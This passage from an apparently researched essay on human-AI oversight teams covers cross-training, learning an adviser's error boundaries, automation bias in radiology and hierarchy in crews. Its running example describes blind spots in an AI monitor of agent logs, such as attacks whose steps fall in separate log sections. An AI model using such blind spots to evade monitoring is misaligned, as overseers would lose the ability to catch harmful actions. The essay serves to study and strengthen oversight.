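A larger difficulty is that the two groups differed in more than whether they swapped roles. People who swapped roles could show the robot the right action by drilling the screws themselves, while people in the other group could only rate the actions it tried. The two robots also used different learning algorithms, and only the cross-trained one used predictions of the person's behaviour to plan. A third group could have demonstrated the drilling without the robot taking the person's job. If that group had done as well as the cross-trained group, demonstration would explain the result and role-swapping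 would be unnecessary.

Shah's explanation, reported by MIT News in 2013, is that people who switch roles can better adapt to the robot and learn what it is likely to do. The reasons people stood idle partly support her. Some waited because they didn't know what the robot would do next, and doing its job might have taught them this. But others waited because the robot had failed to learn what they wanted. The similarity score can't show which partner adapted, because it rises in either case.

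### When the person changes their mind

Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) gave a fuller account of the method in *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* and discussed using the entropy measure to detect people's errors as they work. A sudden rise in entropy would mean the person is no longer doing what the robot has learned to expect, so the robot could slow down or keep its distance.

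*Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, by Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, examines six of the 36 trials, most of them with people who changed strategy. One woman placed the screws in the order C-B-A throughout training, then switched to A-B-C with the real robot without realising it, and the entropy rate rose sharply. Another participant changed his order on purpose to see how the system would respond. Six trials are too few for a statistical test, but the rises in entropy rate coincided with changes in behaviour.

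In another trial, the entropy rate hardly changed even though the participant switched from C-B-A to A-B-C in the second round. The calculation includes only the states on the person's preferred path, and the robot hadn't yet learned to drill after each placement, so the team never reached most of those states. A similar warning signal in an oversight team could stay flat during an unfamiliar failure that develops in situations the signal doesn't cover.

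The policies were also not robust when people changed their behaviour after training, as Nikolaidis (2014) found in *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*. He then developed a robot that treats its partner's preference as hidden and infers it from their actions, and its policy coped better with such changes.

### What a reviewer and a monitor could swap

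Unlike the screw task, an oversight team's work is large, and the partners can't always do each other's jobs. Suppose the monitor from the 2 a.m. alert reads ten thousand actions a night. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 28 hours. More training wouldn't help, since she may already understand the monitor's job well and still be unable to do it at that scale.

Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that learning a separate model of every person takes many tedious training rounds when the task is complex. They therefore sorted people into types, because their pilot participants followed only a few main strategies even when very many were possible. Reviewers may also fall into a few types, though perhaps not when they face a failure that none of them has seen before.

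Partial role swaps are still possible. The ones below are extrapolations from the robot studies, none of which tested them.

**The reviewer does the monitor's job for a small sample.** She reads raw stretches of log as the monitor receives them and writes down a suspicion score before she sees the monitor's. In the 2 a.m. case, she would see the blocked requests but nothing about the credentials file, which belongs to an earlier stretch. She would learn from experience that the monitor can't connect the two.

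Two hundred actions would take her about half an hour, but if one action in a thousand is suspicious, a random sample of that size would contain no suspicious actions about 82 per cent of the time. Someone would therefore have to add known or invented bad cases, including some that the monitor missed.

**The monitor takes the reviewer's role.** Before the reviewer decides on an alert, the monitor predicts whether she will close it, pass it on or ask for more records. She sees the prediction only after she decides. This imitates the rotation phase, in which the robot placed screws as it expected the person to. If the monitor correctly predicts that she will close every alert on an update night, whatever the log contains, she may notice that she has stopped reading the logs. Her decisions have become very predictable, or low in entropy, which a manager could easily mistake for good teamwork.

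**The monitor adjusts to reviewers' past decisions.** This is the closest match to the reward update, and also the riskiest. The robot could safely treat the person's choices as correct because the task was to please her. A reviewer's decision to close an alert is a judgement about a matter of fact and may be wrong. A monitor that learns from mistaken closures will score the next such alert lower, so the mistake becomes harder to discover. (Reviewers who train beside a monitor can pick up its blind spots in the same way.)

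It would be safer for the monitor to use everyday decisions to learn which records a reviewer likes attached, and in what order, but to change its suspicion scores based only on cases that somebody later investigated in full.

Later work with robots bears on how far a machine should defer to its partner. Nikolaidis and Forlizzi's 2017 summary describes an experiment in which people steered a robotic arm toward one of two bottles, while the robot had information suggesting the other was better. One version of the robot always followed the person, and another always went to the better bottle. The third tested whether people were willing to adapt and guided only those who were.

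The adaptive robot outperformed the one that always followed people and received similar trust ratings. The robot that ignored people necessarily did best on the task, because the researchers had defined which bottle was better, but people trusted it less. A monitor has no predefined right answer, so its explanation of an alert may be wrong. The experiment still gives a reason to let a monitor try to persuade a reviewer who disagrees, for example by raising the alert again with the evidence she hasn't opened.

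### Training with AI partners since then

The National Academies committee devoted a chapter of its 2022 report to training teams of people and AI. It considered procedural training, cross-training and perturbation training, and recommended that researchers adapt each one for mixed teams, then test whether it is feasible and improves performance. It left open whether training methods for human teams are adequate for mixed ones, and warned that many may be logistically impractical. It also advised training people with both accurate and inaccurate AI, so that teams can cope when the AI fails.

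The committee listed the poor language abilities of AI systems as one of the barriers to training, but this is much less of a problem with current language models. It is still difficult to decide how people should divide their attention between learning their own role, the AI's role and how to work with each other.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose perturbation training partly because cross-training becomes impractical as teams grow and roles diverge. Their robot and its human partner practised variations of a task without swapping roles. In a simulated experiment with 36 person-robot pairs, those that had practised variations did better on the new tasks least like their last training task than those that had repeated one procedure. The researchers didn't compare perturbation training with cross-training, so the result doesn't establish which would work better with a machine partner.

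An easier alternative is to give people a written description of the AI. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared this with practice in a simulated surveillance mission. Sixty participants each flew one aircraft alongside an AI-controlled one and searched for targets, some of which could shoot at the aircraft. One group read six pages about the AI's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another had a training round with the AI, and a control group learned only how to command it.

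Reading about the AI and practising with it both helped people form sophisticated strategies sooner than the control group. The readers adopted these strategies fastest, but they also became cautious, which kept them from high scores. Those who practised learned much of the same information by watching the AI and were more willing to experiment, although they felt less sure of how it worked internally. Participants found it most useful to know how the AI chose its targets and what it did better than they could. Most found its exact formulas too complicated to use during the mission.

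Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration. In an oversight team, a reviewer might read about what the monitor receives and how it scores a log, then work through prepared cases with it, then try to fool it. But the AI in their study followed fixed rules, so it was easier to describe in six pages than a language model would be.

The order of practice may matter too. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people given early guidance on using an AI partner in an unfamiliar logistics task worked with it much more robustly than people who learned at their own pace. This is evidence against giving new reviewers access to a monitor and leaving them to get used to it.

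People who train with AI seem to like the idea of cross-training. In interviews, 22 competitive gamers favoured it as a way to build collaboration and understand an AI teammate's role. Their answers are evidence of what they want, but don't show whether cross-training would make them play better. An online experiment with a teammate based on ChatGPT found some sign of an effect. Positional modelling, or watching the other job done, improved shared understanding, trust and team effectiveness.

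Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied role switching during a task, with 21 chess players who shared each move with an AI. On each turn, the person decided whether to choose the type of piece or the move, and the AI did the other part. Players mostly kept the role they had, and the moves after a switch tended to be worse. They may have switched because the position had become difficult, in which case the switch didn't cause the worse moves. Even so, the study doesn't support having a reviewer take over the monitor's job for the first time during an incident.

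Other proposals rely on discussion after the event. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* recommends that clinical teams use simulator debriefings to examine whether they questioned the AI's output properly and whether they used it. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* suggests that reviews after an operation should update both the AI model and the human procedures, including the thresholds for escalating a problem. A debriefing on the 2 a.m. alert could change both the monitor's scores and the reviewer's form. It would at least give someone a chance to check whether the reviewer's past decisions were right before the monitor learns from them.

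Such training also goes out of date. The National Academies committee points out that an AI teammate can keep learning new skills, so people will have to reassess the training constantly. A developer can replace the model behind a monitor overnight, whereas a security engineer's job changes little from month to month. A reviewer who spent a week learning to predict the old model may be confidently wrong about the new one, much as the robot was when its partner changed the order of the screws.

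## Reviewers learning where an automated adviser fails

A reviewer can know different kinds of things about a monitor. She may know how it works, for instance that it is a language model trained to predict text. She may know what data it receives, such as short stretches of the log but never the maintenance calendar. She may also know when it fails, for instance that it tends to miss an attack whose steps are an hour apart. A training course could explain in detail how the monitor works and still leave reviewers unable to say which alerts to doubt.

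### Learning an error boundary by trial and error

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) distinguished knowing how a system works from knowing when it errs, and tested how well people learn the latter. The study predates today's language models, but the researchers controlled exactly when the machine failed, which is hard to do with a real system.

Participants hired online watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line and decided whether each was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. A participant could accept it, or press a "compute" button that supplied the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. If Marvin is right with probability $p$, accepting is worthwhile only when

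$$4p - 16(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.8$$

The rule for what counted as defective was random, so nobody could judge the objects for themselves. The only way to earn much was to learn Marvin's error boundary.

The researchers wrote each boundary as a formula. In a simple one, Marvin fails on red squares. In a more complex one, it fails on red squares and small circles. People earned less with the two-part boundary. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to rule out.

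Marvin, the automated adviser, failed on every small circle. One worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override it on those too, and slipped on a red one again. After that, she worked out that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her mistakes before round 45. A reviewer could similarly come to believe that the monitor misses stolen credentials only on update nights, when it misses them every night.

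Bansal and colleagues then made Marvin's errors less regular. In the one-sided versions, Marvin was always right on objects that didn't match the formula, but failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of those that did. Workers still improved with practice, though the added randomness made it harder to learn when to trust Marvin. In the two-sided version, Marvin failed on 85 per cent of objects that matched the formula and 15 per cent of those that didn't. Close to half of the workers chose the best action, and that share barely rose.

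Part of that failure may have been indifference. Outside the two-sided formula, accepting Marvin's advice earned on average

$$0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1 \text{ cent}$$

compared with 4 cents when it never failed there. A worker who pressed "compute" every time gave up very little.

The experiments probably overstate how easily a reviewer would learn. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who tried and couldn't learn. The workers found out after every object whether they had been right, and they had a button that supplied the right answer. A reviewer has no such button and may never find out that she wrongly closed an alert.

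Knowing what information a monitor receives can help a reviewer learn when it fails, because some errors look random only to someone who lacks that information. Suppose a monitor reads a log in sections and overlooks two related events whenever they fall in different sections. A reviewer who reads the log as one continuous record would see no pattern in these misses. If her screen marked the section breaks, she could quickly learn the rule.

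Bansal and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that updating to a more accurate model can hurt the team if the new model fails on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. They measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose the old monitor is right on 80 cases out of 100, and the reviewer catches every error because she knows exactly which 20 to check. The new monitor is right on 90, but 8 of its 10 errors fall among the 80 cases she doesn't check, so those 8 get through. Its compatibility is 72 out of 80, or 90 per cent.

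*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. It links team performance to people's ability to detect errors and understand the system's behaviour, as well as to the AI's accuracy.

### Explaining the machine and describing its failures

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining how an AI works helps people catch its mistakes. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter using one. Half watched a video on how to use the tool, and the other half watched one that also explained how it works. The researchers planted spelling and grammar errors in some of the tool's suggestions.

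The people who had heard the explanation understood the tool better and found it easier to use. They also tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues had predicted the opposite from earlier research, and the results of their eight-person pilot had been consistent with that prediction. They suggest that feeling knowledgeable about the tool made people trust it too much.

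Knowing how a system works can still help. Rismani and colleagues cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it. A driver who knows that logic can predict where the system will fail. In the cover letter study, however, the researchers planted the errors themselves, so nobody could have worked out where to look from knowing how language models work.

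The evidence on showing people the information an automated adviser uses is mildly encouraging. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022), 90 people decided whether to land a probe on Mars with advice from a computer. Some saw the conditions the computer assessed, such as dust storms and the angle of entry, and others saw only the resulting flight plan. Those who saw only the flight plan initially agreed with the computer about 60 to 85 per cent of the time, then often switched to its answer. Those who saw the conditions agreed 80 to 95 per cent of the time before they saw its answer, so they had less need to defer to it.

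Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in over-reliance. But their computer was always right, so deferring to it was never a mistake. The experiment shows that people can reach the computer's conclusion themselves when they see what it judges, but it doesn't test whether they can catch the computer's errors.

Mistakes about what an AI can see may be harmful. In a proposal for a workshop on mental models of AI, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent can't read files on a project's ignore list, and so accidentally sends sensitive data to another company.

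Developers can also tell people directly where a system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls details of how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases "behavior descriptions". In *Interaction of Thoughts*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built a shared record of how well the person and the AI each handled different kinds of image, and the person and the AI revised it as they worked. Dividing the labelling according to this record made teams significantly faster and more accurate. The teams used the record to assign images, so the experiment is better evidence for dividing work than for having one party check the other.

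A general warning that an adviser is unreliable helps reviewers much less than knowing where it fails. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when they had been told that the system was unreliable. They could not use the warning to choose which cases to examine more closely, because it applied equally to all of the system's advice.

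These experiments support teaching reviewers when a monitor fails, and what information it receives where that helps them predict failures. They give weaker support for explaining its inner workings. But the comparison is loose, because Bansal and colleagues measured earnings, Srivastava and colleagues measured agreement, and Rismani and colleagues counted errors in letters. Sanchez and colleagues warn that results on mental models are hard to compare because researchers use methods as different as interviews, drawings and prediction tests.

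### When the monitor and the reviewer miss the same incidents

A second check is valuable for catching what the first one missed. One objection to teaching reviewers a great deal about their monitor is that if they come to read the log as it does, they may miss the same things.

Suppose there are 100 incidents, the monitor misses 20 of them, and a reviewer who examines everything misses 30 per cent. The number that escape both is

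$$100 \times P(\text{monitor misses}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses} \mid \text{monitor misses})$$

If the reviewer's misses are independent of the monitor's, she misses 30 per cent of the 20 incidents the monitor misses, so 6 incidents go undetected. If she misses 60 per cent of those 20, 12 go undetected.

| Incidents out of 100 | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 56 | 62 |
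| Only the monitor catches | 24 | 18 |
| Only the reviewer catches | 14 | 8 |
| Both miss | 6 | 12 |

The reviewer misses 30 incidents in both columns, and the monitor misses 20. A manager who tested them separately would get the same scores for both columns and wouldn't learn that twice as many incidents were getting through in one of them.

One reply is that knowing the monitor can also make the overlap smaller than it would be if the reviewer's misses were independent of the monitor's. A reviewer who knows the monitor's weak points can spend more time on them. She might then miss only 2 of the 20 errors the monitor misses, but 28 of the other 80 because she had less time for them. Her overall miss rate would still be 30 per cent, but those 28 matter less because the monitor catches them.

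The answer depends on what the reviewer learns. If the monitor sorts alerts into network faults, stolen credentials and harmful code, a reviewer trained on that list may read logs with those categories in mind. Her mental model is then very similar to the monitor's and inaccurate in the same place, so she passes over the messages in the shared folder, as the monitor does, because they fit none of the categories.

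The calculation also assumes that the reviewer examines everything. The reviewer in the 2 a.m. case sees only what the monitor flags, so she would catch none of its 20 misses, however well she understood it.

### Mammogram readers given wrong advice

Radiology offers the clearest tests of how people come to adopt a machine's errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating presented as an AI system's. These ratings were correct for the first 10 images but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

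| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. Accepting every suggestion would have given the right rating for 28 of the 40 images, or 70 per cent. Weighted by the number of right and wrong suggestions, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of roughly 62 per cent for the inexperienced radiologists and 71 per cent for the very experienced ones, so the human check improved accuracy by about one percentage point at best.

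Nobody taught the radiologists where the system fails, so the experiment doesn't refute the idea that knowing a machine's weak points helps. If anything, they learned from the ten correct suggestions at the start that the system didn't fail. Training reviewers only on cases that the monitor handles well might have the same effect.

A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment didn't measure how they would have performed without one.

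In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten breast-screening readers in the British health service read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71 per cent of these alone and 39 per cent with the AI.

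The miss rate on those cancers therefore rose from 29 to 61 per cent. At those rates, a reviewer would let through about 6 of the 20 missed incidents in the earlier example before seeing the monitor's output, and about 12 after. The readers and images were the same both times, so shared difficulty can't explain the rise, although some cancers are presumably hard for both people and machines to see.

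The readers didn't follow every kind of wrong advice. On 14 healthy cases where the AI had flagged something, the share they correctly cleared (their specificity) rose from 21 to 39 per cent. A reader can examine a mark on the image and reject it, but a missed cancer has no mark to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' advice that vendors should focus on reducing misses without adding prompts. Readers took 34 seconds on images with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on those with none.

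The readers' eyes also paused on the image less often when the AI had missed a cancer, at 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47. Taib and colleagues think the readers searched less because the AI had flagged nothing. That is plausible, but a 6 per cent drop in fixations seems small beside such a large drop in detection, so the readers may also have looked at some cancers and dismissed them. The unaided reading also always came first, so the order may have affected the results. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that the readers had little experience of working with AI.

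Other studies have found that radiologists perform better with AI. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a study by Jesse Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists using AI detected lesions more accurately and gave more attention to suspicious areas. The study involved 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and reading time did not differ significantly with AI (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

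An automated adviser can help a reviewer catch more incidents overall while increasing the number that both of them miss. Suppose a reviewer who sees the monitor's output catches 76 of the 80 incidents it flagged, but only 8 of the 20 it missed. Her total is 84, up from 70 when she worked alone, which would count as a success in most tests. But the number of incidents missed by both has doubled from 6 to 12.

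### Keeping the reviewer's errors separate

Having people decide before they see the machine's answer does not always stop them from following its mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a study in which the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and his colleagues tested both orders with six radiologists and 200 mammograms. They secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong advice in 36.1 per cent of the altered cases. When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 33.9 per cent.

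Deciding first therefore did little to stop people from giving in, but it does leave a record of what they thought beforehand. If an oversight team counts the reviewer's first answer as well as her revised one, instead of letting the revision replace it, the team can send a case to the specialist whenever either she or the monitor initially flagged it as suspicious.

The two error rates fell to 17.8 and 17.2 per cent when the radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps came in the last phase of the study, so the radiologists' extra practice may explain some of the improvement. Pesapane himself warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that such a map can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He would teach residents where a tool fails in their own department and have them write a line whenever they disagree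 with the AI.

Dratsch suggested other remedies to the Radiological Society of North America, including showing users the probability of each output and teaching them about the system's reasoning. The results with the writing tool are a reason to test that teaching before relying on it.

Data from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, suggest that shared training doesn't necessarily make people's errors coincide. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compares how often pairs of forecasters were wrong together, after allowing for each person's accuracy and the difficulty of each question. The organisers assigned training at random, and pairs with the same training were wrong together no more often than pairs with different training. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams.

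This evidence suggests that sharing answers creates more overlap than sharing a method, which supports cross-training reviewers while keeping their first judgements private. But a forecasting course teaches people how to approach questions, whereas reviewers who work beside a monitor may pick up its particular judgements.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) comes closer to that situation. In a cancer-diagnosis task, people who had AI help only during training later diagnosed 71.0 per cent of cases correctly on their own, compared with 67.8 per cent for people who never had AI help. The researchers then formed imaginary committees from each group and took each committee's majority vote.

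| Accuracy | AI during training only | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Committee vote | 73.3% | 70.5% |
| Committee vote if errors were independent | 79.7% | 75.6% |
| Loss from shared errors (percentage points) | 6.4 | 5.1 |

The people trained with AI lost slightly more to shared errors, as the objection predicts, but their committees were still more accurate. A separate score for shared errors fell from 47.1 to 41.3, perhaps because the people trained with AI made fewer errors of any kind. So the evidence that learning from a machine spreads its blind spots is much weaker than the evidence that seeing its answers does.

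The benefit of knowing the weak points also depends on having time to use that knowledge. Suppose the reviewer has time to read 2 per cent of the log beyond the alerts, and catches 70 per cent of the incidents in what she reads. If she picks stretches at random, she will find on average 0.28 of the 20 incidents the monitor missed. Now suppose that 10 of the 20 fall in the stretches just after a software update, which make up 4 per cent of the log. If she reads only from those stretches, she will cover half of them and find 3.5 incidents on average.

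She should still read some stretches at random, because the list of weak points contains only failures that somebody has already found. The list may also be wrong after the next update. In an editorial on the Taib study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers might overlook a change in performance after new software arrives. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases.

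## Rank and speaking up in aircraft, on mountains and in laboratory teams

A reviewer who knows where the monitor tends to fail still has to persuade someone with the authority to act. In the 2 a.m. alert, the timing bothers her, but the specialist is satisfied that the software update explains everything, and the incident lead reads only a summary. Critics of hierarchy expect a team like this to fail to use what its junior members know. Defenders reply that somebody has to settle disagreements, especially when time is short.

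The two sides often mean different things by "hierarchy". It can mean unequal voice, where the reviewer speaks less than the specialist or her words count for less; unequal information, where she sees logs that the lead never opens; or clear decision rights, where everyone knows that the lead may pause the agent. A lead with sole authority to pause the agent can still ask the most junior reviewer to speak first. A group of supposed equals may never contradict its unofficial expert, yet not know who is allowed to stop the work.

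### First officers who did not challenge the captain

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The crews made 302 identifiable errors. Seventy of these were failures to monitor a colleague or challenge their mistake, and such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers, who rank below the captain, made 54 of the 70.

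In one accident, the captain didn't compare the remaining fuel with the time and distance to the airport. The first officer was worried about the fuel but didn't say so in time.

The figure of 31 out of 37 makes the problem look worse than it is, because there is usually no accident when a first officer catches a serious error. A collection of accidents will therefore mostly contain errors that nobody caught. The NTSB had no comparable record of how often first officers challenge captains on flights that land safely.

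Comparing different kinds of error within the accidents is more informative. The last column below shows the share of errors that went unchallenged for each of the four most common types of unchallenged error.

| Type of error | Total | Unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness, such as flying at the wrong height | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
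| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedural, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |

These shares are minimums. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration about the study, explains that the investigators left out some unchallenged errors because there was too little evidence. When a crew member stayed silent about several similar errors, the investigators linked that silence to only one of them.

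The contrast between tactical and procedural errors fits the idea that rank discourages people from speaking up. Nobody can dispute that a switch is in the wrong position, but questioning a captain's decision to land may look like questioning his authority. Also, 20 of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors were failures to act. The NTSB points out that in such cases there is no particular moment when a first officer needs to speak, and he may wait, hoping the captain will soon correct the error.

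Situational awareness errors went unchallenged even more often, and rank is a less obvious explanation for this. Both pilots may have had the same wrong idea of where the aircraft was. The investigators couldn't tell whether a first officer had missed an error or had noticed it and kept quiet.

Being busy is another reason for silence. The NASA scientist Key Dismukes and his co-authors studied 107 incident reports about cockpit distractions. In 35 of them, the pilot who wasn't flying said other duties had kept him from monitoring closely enough to catch an error in time. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues cite another review, of 24 accidents in which an aircraft under control flew into the ground. Crews had failed to monitor properly in half of them. A reviewer with thirty alerts waiting could fail in the same way, even with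 a friendly boss.

Airlines already have a rule that should make it easier to challenge a captain. At set points during an approach, such as 500 feet above the ground, the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and configuration must be within stated limits. If they aren't, the crew should abandon the landing and go around. In principle, the first officer only has to read out a number. But captains failed to go around 16 times in 10 of the accidents, and half of those failures involved approaches outside the limits. Written limits are evidently not enough when the person who must obey them is also in charge.

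In one accident, the first officer had plenty of influence, but the captain did not exercise his right to stop the aircraft. In December 1990, a DC-9 taxied without clearance onto an active runway in Detroit in poor visibility, and a Boeing 727 struck it during take-off. The NTSB concluded that the DC-9's captain and first officer had practically swapped roles, and it listed this among the probable causes because neither of them stopped the aircraft.

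### Leaders who feel powerful

In accident records, the effects of rank are hard to separate from those of fatigue, workload and inexperience. For example, more than half of the first officers in the accidents the NTSB studied were in their first year in that position. Experiments can separate these effects.

In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) tested what happens when a leader feels powerful. Before the team met, they asked some leaders to write a few sentences about a time when they had controlled something another person wanted or had been in a position to evaluate someone.

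In the first experiment, 20 student teams climbed a simulated Mount Everest, with members in roles such as physician and photographer. Teammates estimated that the leaders who had written about power did 33 per cent of the talking, compared with 19 per cent for other leaders. The teams whose leaders had written about power achieved 59 per cent of their goals, compared with 76 per cent for the other teams.

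In the second experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder. Everyone received the same 45 clues, and eight more were divided among the members, so a team had to pool those eight to identify the murderer. One person in each team wrote about either having power or shopping for groceries. In half of the teams, that person also wore a name tag reading "LEADER".

Among the teams with a labelled leader, 3 of 12 named the right suspect when the leader had written about power, and 9 of 12 did when the leader had written about shopping. In the teams without a label, the writing task made little difference, and 14 of 24 were right. (These counts are calculated from the published percentages.)

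The writing task made people slightly more domineering whether or not they wore the tag. But they talked more only if they wore it, presumably because their teammates gave way to someone with a title. The harm came when both things happened: the leader felt powerful and teammates deferred.

This experiment isolates unequal voice unusually well. The team had to agree on a suspect, so the labelled leader had no special right to decide. The leader also held two of the eight extra clues, while each teammate held three. The title did no detectable harm when the leader had written about shopping.

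In the third experiment, 38 teams of four chose a chief financial officer. The best candidate looked bad on the information that everyone had, and a team could discover the candidate's strengths only by combining what individual members knew. None of the nine teams whose leader had written about power chose the best candidate, compared with five of nine whose leader hadn't.

The researchers also told the leaders of the remaining teams that the members represented different roles, that "everyone has something unique to contribute in this task", and that hearing everyone's views could be critical. About half of these teams chose correctly, whether or not the leader had written about power, so the harm had disappeared.

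This remedy would take very little effort, but the evidence for it is thin. The test of whether the instruction changed the effect of power had a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Tost and colleagues also relied on members' estimates of who talked. They caution that a commanding leader may do better in a crisis that leaves no time to consult everyone.

Questions about data in other papers that Francesca Gino co-authored are another reason to want a replication. Data Colada raised them in a series of blog posts, and she has denied wrongdoing. One of the posts, *My Class Year Is Harvard*, announced that some of her co-authors would trace the origin of the data in all of their joint work. Their website, Many Co-Authors, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all three of these experiments. Under the wording of the site's question, involvement could mean only that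 the study ran on her survey account, so the listing isn't evidence of a problem with the experiments. But nobody should base a policy on them until an independent group has obtained the same result.

### More summits and more deaths

Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015), in *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and mortality in high-stakes teams*, examined records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. Expeditions from countries whose cultures place more value on hierarchy had more climbers reach the summit, but also had more climbers die.

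The pattern held for groups but not for solo climbers, which suggests that it reflects how the groups worked and not just what climbers from those countries are like. The researchers' explanation is that hierarchy helps a team coordinate but discourages members from sharing worries. They also surveyed experienced climbers from 27 countries, who expected both effects.

The records don't show whether anyone kept quiet. The measure of hierarchy describes a country's values, so an easy-going expedition from a hierarchical country would count as hierarchical. Well-coordinated teams may also get higher and spend longer in dangerous places, so the same coordination could produce the summits and some of the deaths. The researchers controlled for risk preferences, but only as far as they could measure them.

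Even so, the finding is a useful warning about how to judge an oversight team. If a company measures how much work its agents finish and how quickly the team clears alerts, a strict hierarchy may seem successful for months. The harm would come in the rare case where someone had a doubt and didn't mention it.

Across many kinds of teams, the average effect of hierarchy is small and negative. Greer, de Jong and colleagues (2018), in *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness*, pooled 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. Hierarchy correlated −0.08 with performance and −0.11 with viability, roughly a team's capacity to keep working together. The correlation with performance accounts for less than one per cent of the variation between teams. In their earlier meta-analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found a stronger correlation, 0.38, between team cognition and performance.

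The average effect was small, but Greer and colleagues found that hierarchy did more harm when membership was unstable, members had different skills, or the ranking could change. It did relatively better when the task was ambiguous. The researchers attribute the harm to conflict, and found no support for the idea that hierarchy helps overall by improving coordination.

Members of an oversight team rotate through night shifts and have different skills, which should make hierarchy more harmful, but they also face ambiguous evidence, which should make it more useful. We can't tell from the meta-analysis which effect would be stronger in such a team. We also can't tell whether voice or decision rights were responsible for the effects of hierarchy, because the studies measured hierarchy in different ways.

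### Leaders who hand authority down and take it back

In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) described a hierarchy that seems to preserve the benefits of rank. They observed and interviewed staff at a US trauma centre, where teams formed and dissolved as patients arrived and doctors came and went. An attending surgeon, a more junior surgeon called a fellow, or a trainee could lead a patient's treatment.

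The senior surgeons repeatedly handed active leadership to trainees and took it back. A trainee might run a straightforward case while a senior surgeon watched, then step aside if the patient deteriorated. Everybody knew who outranked whom, so the senior surgeon could take over without an argument and return control later.

This is consistent with the finding that changeable rankings do more harm, because the ranks in the trauma centre didn't change. Only the active role moved, and the most senior person present could always settle who held it. People who can climb a ranking by winning arguments have a reason to fight, which a temporary handover doesn't give them.

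Klein and colleagues concluded that this arrangement let the teams perform reliably while training their juniors. They studied one centre in depth and had no comparison group, so they can't show that patients would have fared worse under a flatter or stricter system.

The studies bear on different parts of the question.

| Research | Unequal voice | Unequal information | Clear decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|
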